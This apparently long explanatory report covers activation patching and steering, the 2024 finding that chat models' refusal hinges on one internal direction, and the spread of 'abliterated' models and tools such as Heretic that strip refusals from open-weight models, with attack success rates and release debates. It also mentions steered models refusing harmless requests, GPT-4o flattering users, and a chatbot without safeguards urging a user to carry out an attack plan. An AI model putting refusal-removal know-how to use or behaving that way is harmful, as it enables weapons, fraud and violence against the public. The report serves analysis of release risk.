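# Releasing Tools That Edit a Model's Internal Activations: Jailbreak Risk and Controlled Release

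## How researchers edit a model's internal activations, and what releasing a tool can mean

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them with a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, even its developers do not understand how it works inside. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In its mechanistic branch, researchers change something inside a model while it runs and see how this affects the text it produces.

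Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with, say, building a weapon. Software that researchers use to edit a model's internal activations can also switch that refusal off, so anyone who builds such software has to decide whether to publish it, to whom and in what form. A sensible decision depends on what the edits consist of, which models can be edited this way, and what other protection remains when refusal is gone.

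### Copying an activation from one run to another

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, cuts "Colosseum" into four tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for beginners, explains that the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines that list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 1,260 such lists. The model converts the final layer's list for the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

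None of these numbers carries a label. To find out which of them matter for a given answer, researchers use activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and saves the activations.
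2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen point overwrites the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Lincroft and colleagues copied a single activation from the word "Tower" in one prompt onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in another. The model's answer changed from Rome to Paris, even though the second prompt mentioned only the Colosseum, so the copied activation must have carried the information about which landmark was meant.

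Most patches shift the answer only part of the way, so researchers need a number. A common choice is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which is positive when Paris leads and negative when Rome does. The restored effect is then:

restored effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 2.5. The patch has raised the score by 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5 out of a possible 4 − (−2) = 6, so that one activation restores 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, or three quarters, of the effect. A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean behaviour, and 0 means it changes nothing. The ratio becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are almost equal, because the divisor is then close to zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses the same formula and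 keeps only pairs of prompts whose scores differ by more than 0.5. By repeating the patch at every layer and position, a researcher can map where in the model the landmark matters.

Such a map proves less than it may seem to. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher has to copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks. These tests can disagree. If an answer needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, while corrupting one has no effect. Some models also contain backup components that take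 over when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. The method of corruption also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect in GPT-2 XL (an older OpenAI model) was two to five times as high when they corrupted the subject of a factual prompt with random noise as when they swapped in a similar subject.

These cautions are for people who want to explain a model. Someone who only wants to change its behaviour can ignore most of them, because an edit that works is good enough even if nobody understands why.

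### From locating causes to pushing behaviour

Researchers patch in order to locate causes. When they want to push behaviour one way, they steer. Activation steering starts from a direction, a pattern across many activation values that tends to track one concept or behaviour, and adds some amount of it while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

A positive strength increases the concept's influence on the model's output, and a negative strength reduces it. In the best-known demonstration, which was harmless, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in one of their models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The model then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, describes the experiment in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Steering can also unintentionally damage other abilities,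 which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to sell it as a service.

An activation-editing tool that is general enough for research will usually support both patching and steering. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, observe that research on model internals follows a common pattern in which the researcher inserts code between two steps of the model's computation. Their open-source library, NNsight, provides a general way to do this, letting the user read the numbers at a chosen point and replace them. The user is patching if the new numbers come from another run, and steering if they come from adding a direction. In one of their examples, the researchers fix just three values inside a small Llama model, and it produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". A toolmaker can narrow what a tool does by restricting its interface. Lincroft and colleagues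 did this with PatchLens, where users can only drag one activation at a time from one prompt onto another. They did it to keep the lesson clear for beginners and did not give safety as a reason.

Safety research has gained some concrete results from this work, though its aims are much larger. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues list among those aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how models will act in new situations, and they concede that the field still has far to go. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers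 can also use a direction that tracks a character trait to suppress that trait in a finished model, to watch for it, or to keep the model from acquiring it in training.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model is behaving as its usual assistant self rather than playing another character. Many jailbreaks (methods of making a model answer requests it was trained to refuse) work by persuading the model to play a role, such as a broker who arranges insider trading. The researchers set a minimum value along the direction. When the model's activations fell below that minimum, the software raised them back to it, and otherwise it left them alone. Across 1,100 combinations of role-playing jailbreaks and harmful questions, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on two open-weight models, without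 lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That is a good result, but the figure comes from the best of many settings the researchers tried, so the gain might be smaller on fresh jailbreaks. Reversing the vector's sign also turns it from a safeguard into something closer to an attack. Lu and colleagues report that steering away from the assistant end made models take on other characters more readily, and they found that a model is more likely to give harmful answers once it has left its assistant role.

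### The safeguards, and what is left of them after a download

Models learn to refuse requests during training. In the first stage, a model learns only to continue text, including harmful text. In the second, developers train it on selected conversations and human ratings of its answers until it behaves as a helpful assistant that declines certain requests. This tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as the model's other abilities. Researchers found in 2024 that it depends to a surprising extent on a single direction in the model's internal activations, which is why activation editing bears so directly on safety.

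Companies that run models on their own servers supplement the model's refusals with other safeguards. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Providers also monitor for patterns of misuse over time and check accounts to establish who the customer is. They combine these measures because each sometimes fails. Amodei criticizes filters on the grounds that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model and people can discover them only by trial. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

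Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so most of the developer's safeguards no longer apply. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a developer can ship filters with the model, but these are separate programs that users can easily leave off. Central monitoring and customer checks are generally lost too, because the developer no longer stands between the user and the model. Trained refusal is part of the weights, so a user who downloads the model and only chats with it will still encounter it, but a user who sets out to remove it can do so. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious.

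Removing dangerous material from the training data may survive attacks better than safeguards added later, because the model never learns the material and an attacker has less to bring out. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has markedly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, though it proved ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove whole areas of science. It does little for simpler tendencies, such as the readiness to refuse.

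A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

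### Which models an editing tool can reach

To edit activations a person needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters or activations and not only to the text it produces. An ordinary chat interface gives none. Someone who types into ChatGPT can try to talk the model out of refusing, but has no means of reaching the numbers inside, and an activation-editing tool on that person's own computer has nothing to edit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their work: NNsight gives no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude. (The companies can of course edit their own models. Anthropic has an internal system for the purpose.)

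The direct threat is therefore to open-weight models, where the user has full access to the model, and to services that run a model on their own machines and let customers read or change its activations remotely. One such service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service built by the same team as NNsight. Users send it a description of an experiment, and it runs the experiment on a shared copy of a large model and returns the results. It does not give users access to the original parameters, and they can work only with models whose providers have authorised them to do so.

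NDIF serves open-weight models, so a person it turned away might download the same model elsewhere and run it there. That is easy with small models but not with the largest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model of 530 billion parameters that needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory to run. A hosted service supplies computing power along with access, and for the biggest models the computing power may be scarcer. The NNsight team considers it technically feasible for commercial providers of closed models to offer this kind of access without giving up their parameters, and encourages them to do so. A provider that agreed would have to decide which edits to allow, as hosted steering services already do.

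### What there is to release, and how

Releasing a tool involves several separate decisions, because a piece of interpretability research can produce at least five publishable things. They differ in how much work they leave to the recipient.

| What is released | What the recipient still has to do |
|---|---|
| The idea: a statement that some behaviour can be edited | Devise a method, write the software, test it |
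| The paper: the method and its results | Write the software and reproduce the results |
| The code | Run it on a suitable model, with enough skill to tell whether it worked |
| Computed vectors: directions ready for use | Load them into the model they came from |
| An altered model, with the edit made permanent | Download it and type a request |

Each row requires less of the recipient than the one above, and the last requires no knowledge of interpretability. Code also varies in how much work it leaves to the recipient. A general library such as NNsight contains no direction for refusal or anything else, whereas a script for one particular edit may leave almost nothing to do.

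For each item there are several ways to proceed:

- Open release: anyone can download the material, and nobody can recall it.
- Staged release: the developer publishes in steps over time, with a check before each step.
- Gated access: only people whom the developer has vetted receive the material.
- Hosted access: people use the tool on the provider's servers, and neither the tool nor the model leaves them.
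- Partial release: the developer publishes some items and keeps others back, for example a paper without its code.
- Withholding: the developer publishes nothing.

Controlled release can be staged, gated, hosted or partial, and developers can combine these, for example by publishing a paper openly but gating the code. A provider that hosts a tool can log what people do and close accounts. Gating requires the provider to judge people in advance, and it offers little protection against a leak once an approved user has the files. For open-weight models, Casper and colleagues value staging because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and revise their plans before the step they cannot undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is sceptical of restricting access, but still counts staged deployment, safety evaluations before release and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave)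 as a first filter against the most foreseeable harms. It adds that people can strip a model's safeguards afterwards with very little computing power.

### Dual use and marginal risk

A technology is dual-use when the features that make it useful for good purposes also make it useful for harmful ones. The term is older than AI and long referred mainly to goods with both civilian and military applications. Activation-editing tools fit the wider sense because a researcher testing how firmly a model refuses requests may run the same operation as a user trying to remove its refusals. NNsight's developers released their library openly, but warned in their ethics statement that transparency "may also enable abuse of large models" and urged responsible use.

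Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, is more useful for deciding whether to publish a tool than the label "dual-use", which applies to nearly everything in computing. Estimating it requires comparing what would happen with the release to what would happen without it. Suppose someone publishes a second library that does just what NNsight does, and a criminal uses it. The harm is real, but the marginal risk is close to zero because the criminal would otherwise have used NNsight. Counting all the harm people do with a tool therefore overstates how much its release added.

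A convenient interface can change who uses a technique without changing what the technique can do. A programmer with NNsight could already do almost everything PatchLens does. But when Lincroft and colleagues first gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a programming notebook for looking inside a model, the students struggled with the code even when their questions were simple. In a later study, 21 of 32 non-experts who used the drag-and-drop version went on to write their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 who used a different teaching tool. These were lessons with harmless prompts, and the study did not look at misuse. Interpretability researchers disagree about how heavily easier access should count against publishing.

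## The 2024 finding that refusal depends on one internal direction

In 2023, Andy Arditi, an independent researcher, and Oscar Obeso of ETH Zürich began studying how chat models refuse requests, as part of a mentoring scheme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Their mentor, Nina Panickssery of Anthropic, first suggested looking for a direction that tracks refusal. Arditi continued the work in a second programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, where Aaquib Syed of the University of Maryland joined him. Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee of MIT supervised them there. Nanda also co-wrote both Zhang's and Heimersheim's guides to activation patching.

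The team first used activation patching to look for a "refusal circuit", the particular components inside a model that make it decline a request, but found only a rough outline that explained little. So it looked for a direction in the model's activations instead. It found one, and removing that direction from a model was an effective jailbreak.

By 28 April 2024 the team had posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on a research forum, with a notebook of working code. The full paper and its code were public by 18 June, and the paper later appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

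### Two predictions and how the team tested them

The hypothesis was that very different harmful requests all produce the same internal feature in a model, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. In the preview, this hypothesis led to the predictions that erasing the feature would stop the model from refusing harmful requests and that injecting it would make the model refuse harmless ones.

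Neither result would prove much alone. A model that stops refusing after an edit may simply be broken, and one that starts refusing may be reacting to any large, unusual change in its activations. Even a direction that reliably distinguishes harmful from harmless requests might play no part in how the model produces its answer. If removing the direction blocks refusal and adding it produces refusal, that possibility is ruled out. In the terms Heimersheim and Nanda use for patching, the direction is then both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. This is good evidence that the direction causes refusal, though it leaves open whether other directions could have the same effect.

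Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report that both predictions held in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). They tested removal on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment, and addition on 100 harmless requests. They had not used any of these requests to prepare the edits.

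The researchers scored each answer to a harmful request in two ways. The refusal score records whether the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The safety score records whether a separate model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, classifies the answer as harmful. The two scores can differ. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B agreed to help but then explained why the Earth is round, so its answer was neither a refusal nor harmful. An edited Qwen 72B declined another request in its first sentence but then gave a harmful answer.

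The paper shows the rates for most models only in charts, but it gives figures for Llama-3 8B. The edit reduced refusals from 95 to 1 percent of that model's answers, and safe answers from 97 to 15 percent. At least 14 percent of the edited model's answers were therefore safe without being refusals, so counting refusals alone would have overstated how often the attack produced harmful answers.

In the addition test, Gemma 7B refused harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, it declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. It also declined to list present continuous verbs, which it called "illegal and unethical".

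An edited Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when the team asked it to, so the edit must do something more general than make the usual words of refusal unavailable. When asked which of five requests it should reject, the edited model picked the same three as the unedited model, but gave incoherent reasons for its choice.

### What the edit cost the model, and where it failed

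Unlike many jailbreaks, this edit mostly did not make the models' answers worse, which makes it more useful to an attacker. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 percent before the edit and 79.8 after. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 91.2 before and 90.8 after. Both differences are within the noise. Two of the 13 models got measurably worse. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on the mathematics test, and Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU.

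TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite common falsehoods, is the consistent exception. All 13 edited models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a truthful answer looks much like a refusal. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited one speculated about the government's motives. The loss can be larger with newer models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) applied the 2024 method to seven models, most of them newer, and measured drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points.

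The attack's success also varied widely. The 2024 team compared it with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and tested the models with and without their default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). The figures are the percentage of 159 requests to which the edited model gave a harmful answer.

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
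|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's default prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is a single bland sentence. When the team used Llama 2's prompt on two edited Qwen models, it gave little protection. Jailbreak success on Qwen 7B fell from 79.2 to 75.5 percent. Across twelve prompts, success on Llama-2 7B averaged 30 percent and varied widely, while on Qwen 7B it stayed near 77 percent. Llama 2 seems to follow such instructions more closely in general, though the team did not study this systematically.

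The right-hand column matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model themselves decides whether to give it a system prompt. The left-hand column is closer to a hosted service, where the provider sets the prompt. In that column, the edit succeeded less often on Llama 2 than an older attack that tailors a string of text to each request, which worked 28 to 36 percent of the time.

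### The case for publishing

The preview discussed whether publishing a new jailbreak had done more good than harm, and concluded that disclosure introduced no new risk. Its reasons were that people could already undo a model's safety training cheaply by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful examples, and that the developers of all the tested models had also released the versions from before safety training.

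The second argument is weak because a model at that stage only continues text. As the paper notes, it may well respond to a question with another question, so it is a poor substitute for a chat model that follows instructions.

By June, Arditi and colleagues were making a more modest claim. They wrote that their method could produce a jailbroken 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, and conceded that it "marginally lowers the bar" for attacking open-weight models, but still held that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing them. They defended publishing on the grounds that policymakers and researchers need a shared scientific view of how weak current safeguards are. They had been more specific about policy in the preview, where they hoped the finding would inform decisions on whether to release the weights of more powerful models in future, and would prompt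 work on safety training that is harder to undo.

Part of this case rested on claims the team could check in 2024. Earlier studies had removed refusal by fine-tuning, and the team repeated the experiment on Llama-3 8B. Fine-tuning left no refusals and 8 percent safe answers, compared with 1 percent refusals and 15 percent safe answers for the new method. The older technique was therefore at least as effective for an attacker, but the new one saved the work of assembling good training data. The team could also check the cost figure and the tests on 13 models.

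The claim about overall risk was a prediction that depended on how many people who had not bothered with the harder method would use an easier one. Neither the preview nor the paper estimated that number. The comparison with fine-tuning shows only that the marginal risk was small for people who already had the skill and patience to fine-tune a model. The finding led directly to abliteration, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

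The paper made another forecast that weakens its own reassurance. It said the risk of misuse was possibly low with the models of the day but could become significant in the near future as models improved. If the published method still works when more capable open-weight models arrive, people will be able to use it on them, although fine-tuning will be available then too. Neither statement made a separate case for releasing the code as well as the finding, even though the results alone are enough to show that safeguards are weak.

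### Whether one direction is the whole story

The 2024 team called its paper an existence proof and did not claim to have explained refusal. It warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and said it did not know what the direction represented. The team named the "refusal direction" for its effect on refusal, but the direction might represent harm, danger, or something people can't put into words. The team also worked in English, as *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, points out.

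In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a second direction, for harmfulness, and designed a test to distinguish it from the refusal direction. They gave a model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it whether the request could cause harm. Normally the model answers no. Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction still gave a no, which suggests that the two directions represent different things. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so a model can comply with a request that it still represents internally as harmful. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which examined jailbreaks spread over several messages, likewise concluded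 that harmfulness and refusal are "partially distinct".

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction finding more directly. They searched for other directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few mutually perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts, and each mixture controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

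Perpendicular directions can still influence each other as the computation runs through the model's layers, so the researchers also applied a stricter standard. They counted two directions as independent only if removing one left the other just as strongly expressed at every layer. Several directions met this standard, each weaker than the last. They also tried removing several together in a small Gemma model, which had more effect than removing one, as one would expect if each captured a different part of the mechanism. They caution that the directions may be less distinct than they look, because they optimised all of them towards the same target answers.

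Joad and colleagues studied different kinds of refusal. A model may decline because a request is harmful, because it lacks some ability, or because the question is too vague to answer. They computed a direction for each of eleven categories and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, which was to increase refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it was not human, and another made it say tersely that it did not understand.

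These results are largely compatible. Refusal is more complex than "a single direction" suggests, but the claim that one direction can control it has held up fairly well. In the models these researchers tested, one well-chosen direction is enough to switch most refusals on or off. The extra structure does little to help defenders, because if many directions control refusal, an attacker has more places to intervene.

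*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers a reason why refusal is so easy to remove. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, the decision to refuse appeared to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to bypass most of what the model represents about right and wrong. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25 percent to zero, while performance on moral judgments fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. The finding is preliminary because the causal evidence in this single-author preprint comes from one model and 42 matched pairs of requests, and a less direct comparison suggested that Llama draws on broader moral content when it refuses.

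The preprint's account of where refusal comes from also differs from the 2024 paper's. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests activate the refusal direction even before safety training, and inferred that the training reuses an existing direction. Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction before and after training in OLMo-3 and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, which suggests that training creates most of it. The two studies used different models and measurements, so both results could be correct.

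The follow-up studies by Wollschläger, Zhao, Joad and Reblitz-Richardson used fairly small models, with at most 20 billion parameters, compared with up to 72 billion in the 2024 experiments. Wollschläger, Zhao and Joad released their code openly, as Arditi's team had. In their impact statement, Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledged that their findings could help attackers, but judged that the benefit to safety research outweighed this risk, partly because the methods need white-box access.

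## The spread of models with refusal removed, 2024 to 2026

Hobbyists turned the 2024 finding into a method, popularly called abliteration, for making altered models. The name combines "ablation" and "obliteration" (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Abliteration permanently changes a model's parameters, so hobbyists can upload the altered model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and anyone who downloads it gets a model that rarely refuses.

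People were already sharing a growing number of "uncensored" models before abliteration existed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, found 42 new ones on Hugging Face in April 2023, a year before Arditi's team posted its preview. By March 2025 the number had risen to 872. The earliest models must have been made with other methods, such as fine-tuning.

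### From research code to a single command

At first, abliterating a model required someone who could program and understood how a model computes internally, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and uses these models. Then in late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic on GitHub. This free program abliterates a model with one command. The process can take as little as a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that what had been work for a senior data scientist now needed only an internet connection and a $400 laptop.

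Production of uncensored models rose sharply after Heretic appeared. 10a Labs counted about 89 new ones a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, leaving out repackaged copies. Heretic seems to have added to total production rather than simply replacing older methods. Its users made 132 models in November 2025, or 55.5 percent of that month's total. Everyone else made about 106, still more than the earlier monthly average. This split is approximate because a fifth of all the models carried no sign of how their makers had altered them. One Heretic user made uncensored versions of models from 72 families in 79 days.

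*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports a test of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals. Alice ran it on six models and gave each 110 harmful requests, on subjects from phishing to chemical weapons. The altered models answered 96 to 100 percent of them. One model had refused every request before it was altered and refused none afterward, and strong safety training in the original gave no apparent protection. Models already in circulation may be less compliant. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 preprint by Sokhansanj, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

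Hadley reports that researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which is far larger than any model Arditi's team tested. Hadley adds that the process is uncertain at this scale and often makes the model worse.

### Companies that sell access

A model of that size will not run on a laptop, so companies can charge for access to altered models that they run on their own servers. Venice.ai was an early example of such a company. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a prolific hobbyist, and that volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies for people to run at home. Venice.ai also sells access to a model altered with Heretic, alongside mainstream models.

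Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, uses the lack of refusals as its main selling point. In September 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* suggests that the startup is targeting developers annoyed by overcautious mainstream models. Many developers had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

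The startup has put some limits back. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* adds that customers can set further restrictions and that the company is working on preventing violence, but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Without them, hosted access loses some of its main safety advantage, because a provider that does not know who its customers are cannot easily keep out someone whose account it has closed.

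### What the listings count

In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July, and NCITE (2026) reported more than 5,000 in September. The numbers differ partly because people counted different things.

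| Source | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Uncensored models of every kind, including those from before abliteration | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Uncensored models on Hugging Face, 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| NPR | Listings of abliterated models, May 2026 | over 6,000 |
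| Stokel-Walker | Listings tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", July 2026 | more than 6,500 |
| NCITE | Abliterated models, September 2026 | more than 5,000 |

Most of the uploads 10a Labs found were repackaged versions of other uploads. Other users compress a new model so that it fits on ordinary computers, then upload the result as a separate listing, on average 2.4 times per original. At the same ratio, NPR's 6,000 listings would contain only about 1,800 distinct originals. The number could be lower still, because 10a Labs counted uploads without checking whether any two had the same parameters. It also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the uploads, and no human checked the results.

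Downloads would be a better measure of use, but the public figures are poor. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14 percent of the total, and most models must have had far fewer downloads than the average. One person or program can also download the same model many times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the whole open-model market, used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because it found the public counts less precise. Orr gives no count to support the headline claim that "millions" download dangerous models.

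10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. More than a third were general chatbots, and 16 percent were cybersecurity tools. The researchers classed a quarter of the total as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either harmful or legitimate ends. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to install. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to application builders than the supply of newly altered models.

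### Recorded misuse and claimed defensive use

There is little direct evidence of harm. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that studies terrorism, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Alice found a cybercrime forum user asking how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommending Heretic. NPR, which reported both cases, also found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.

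None of these claims and recommendations connects an altered model to a completed attack. The model in the first may not have been abliterated, since "uncensored" also covers fine-tuned models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but that count covers AI tools of every kind. The scarcity of cases is weak evidence of safety, because an altered model running on someone's own computer leaves no record with a provider. Hadley also points out that arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct.

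Security firms and police can use the same models for defence. Schwartz told NPR that they help in catching criminals and in cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said that law enforcement might use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Abliteration.ai similarly argues that defenders need to reproduce quickly what attackers do. SC Media reports that some firms value these models for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Abliteration is not essential for the firms that prefer fine-tuning, and a firm that does need it could get an abliterated model from a provider that vets its customers.

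### Who decides what a model refuses

Weidmann calls refusal training "censorship". He told NPR that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He expects the powerful to stay in power permanently if only they have unrestricted models. He sees an AI model as an information tool, like a search engine, that criminals will use as they would any tool. He is working to keep Heretic available even if platforms such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

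Hadley disputes the comparison with a search engine. His organisation built a test that grades a model's answer against what a competent person could find online in a similar time. In a pilot with 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. He also argues that a model can resolve a person's doubts and make a violent project seem worth pursuing. Hunter worries more about this encouragement than about the information. In an NCITE demonstration, a congressional aide got an attack plan from a chatbot without safeguards, then asked whether to carry it out and was told that he should.

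But only two of Hadley's 27 models had refusal removed, so at least 13 of the 15 that went beyond what the web offers still had their safeguards. His result undermines Weidmann's comparison, but it doesn't show that abliteration is the cause.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, gave Stokel-Walker a narrower objection. He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but distinguishes that from distributing stripped models to everyone. His objection doesn't address Weidmann's complaint about power. A few companies do set the rules for the most widely used chatbots, and a critic can think abliterated models are dangerous while agreeing that those companies have too much say. But Heretic does little to reduce their power, because it cannot change what ChatGPT or Claude refuses. It provides an unrestricted alternative that is somewhat less capable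 than the best closed models.

### Congress, the White House and the hosting platforms

On 22 April 2026, NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration for House members. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that NCITE's researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on the summer's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The model with safeguards refused, and the abliterated one gave a detailed plan. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

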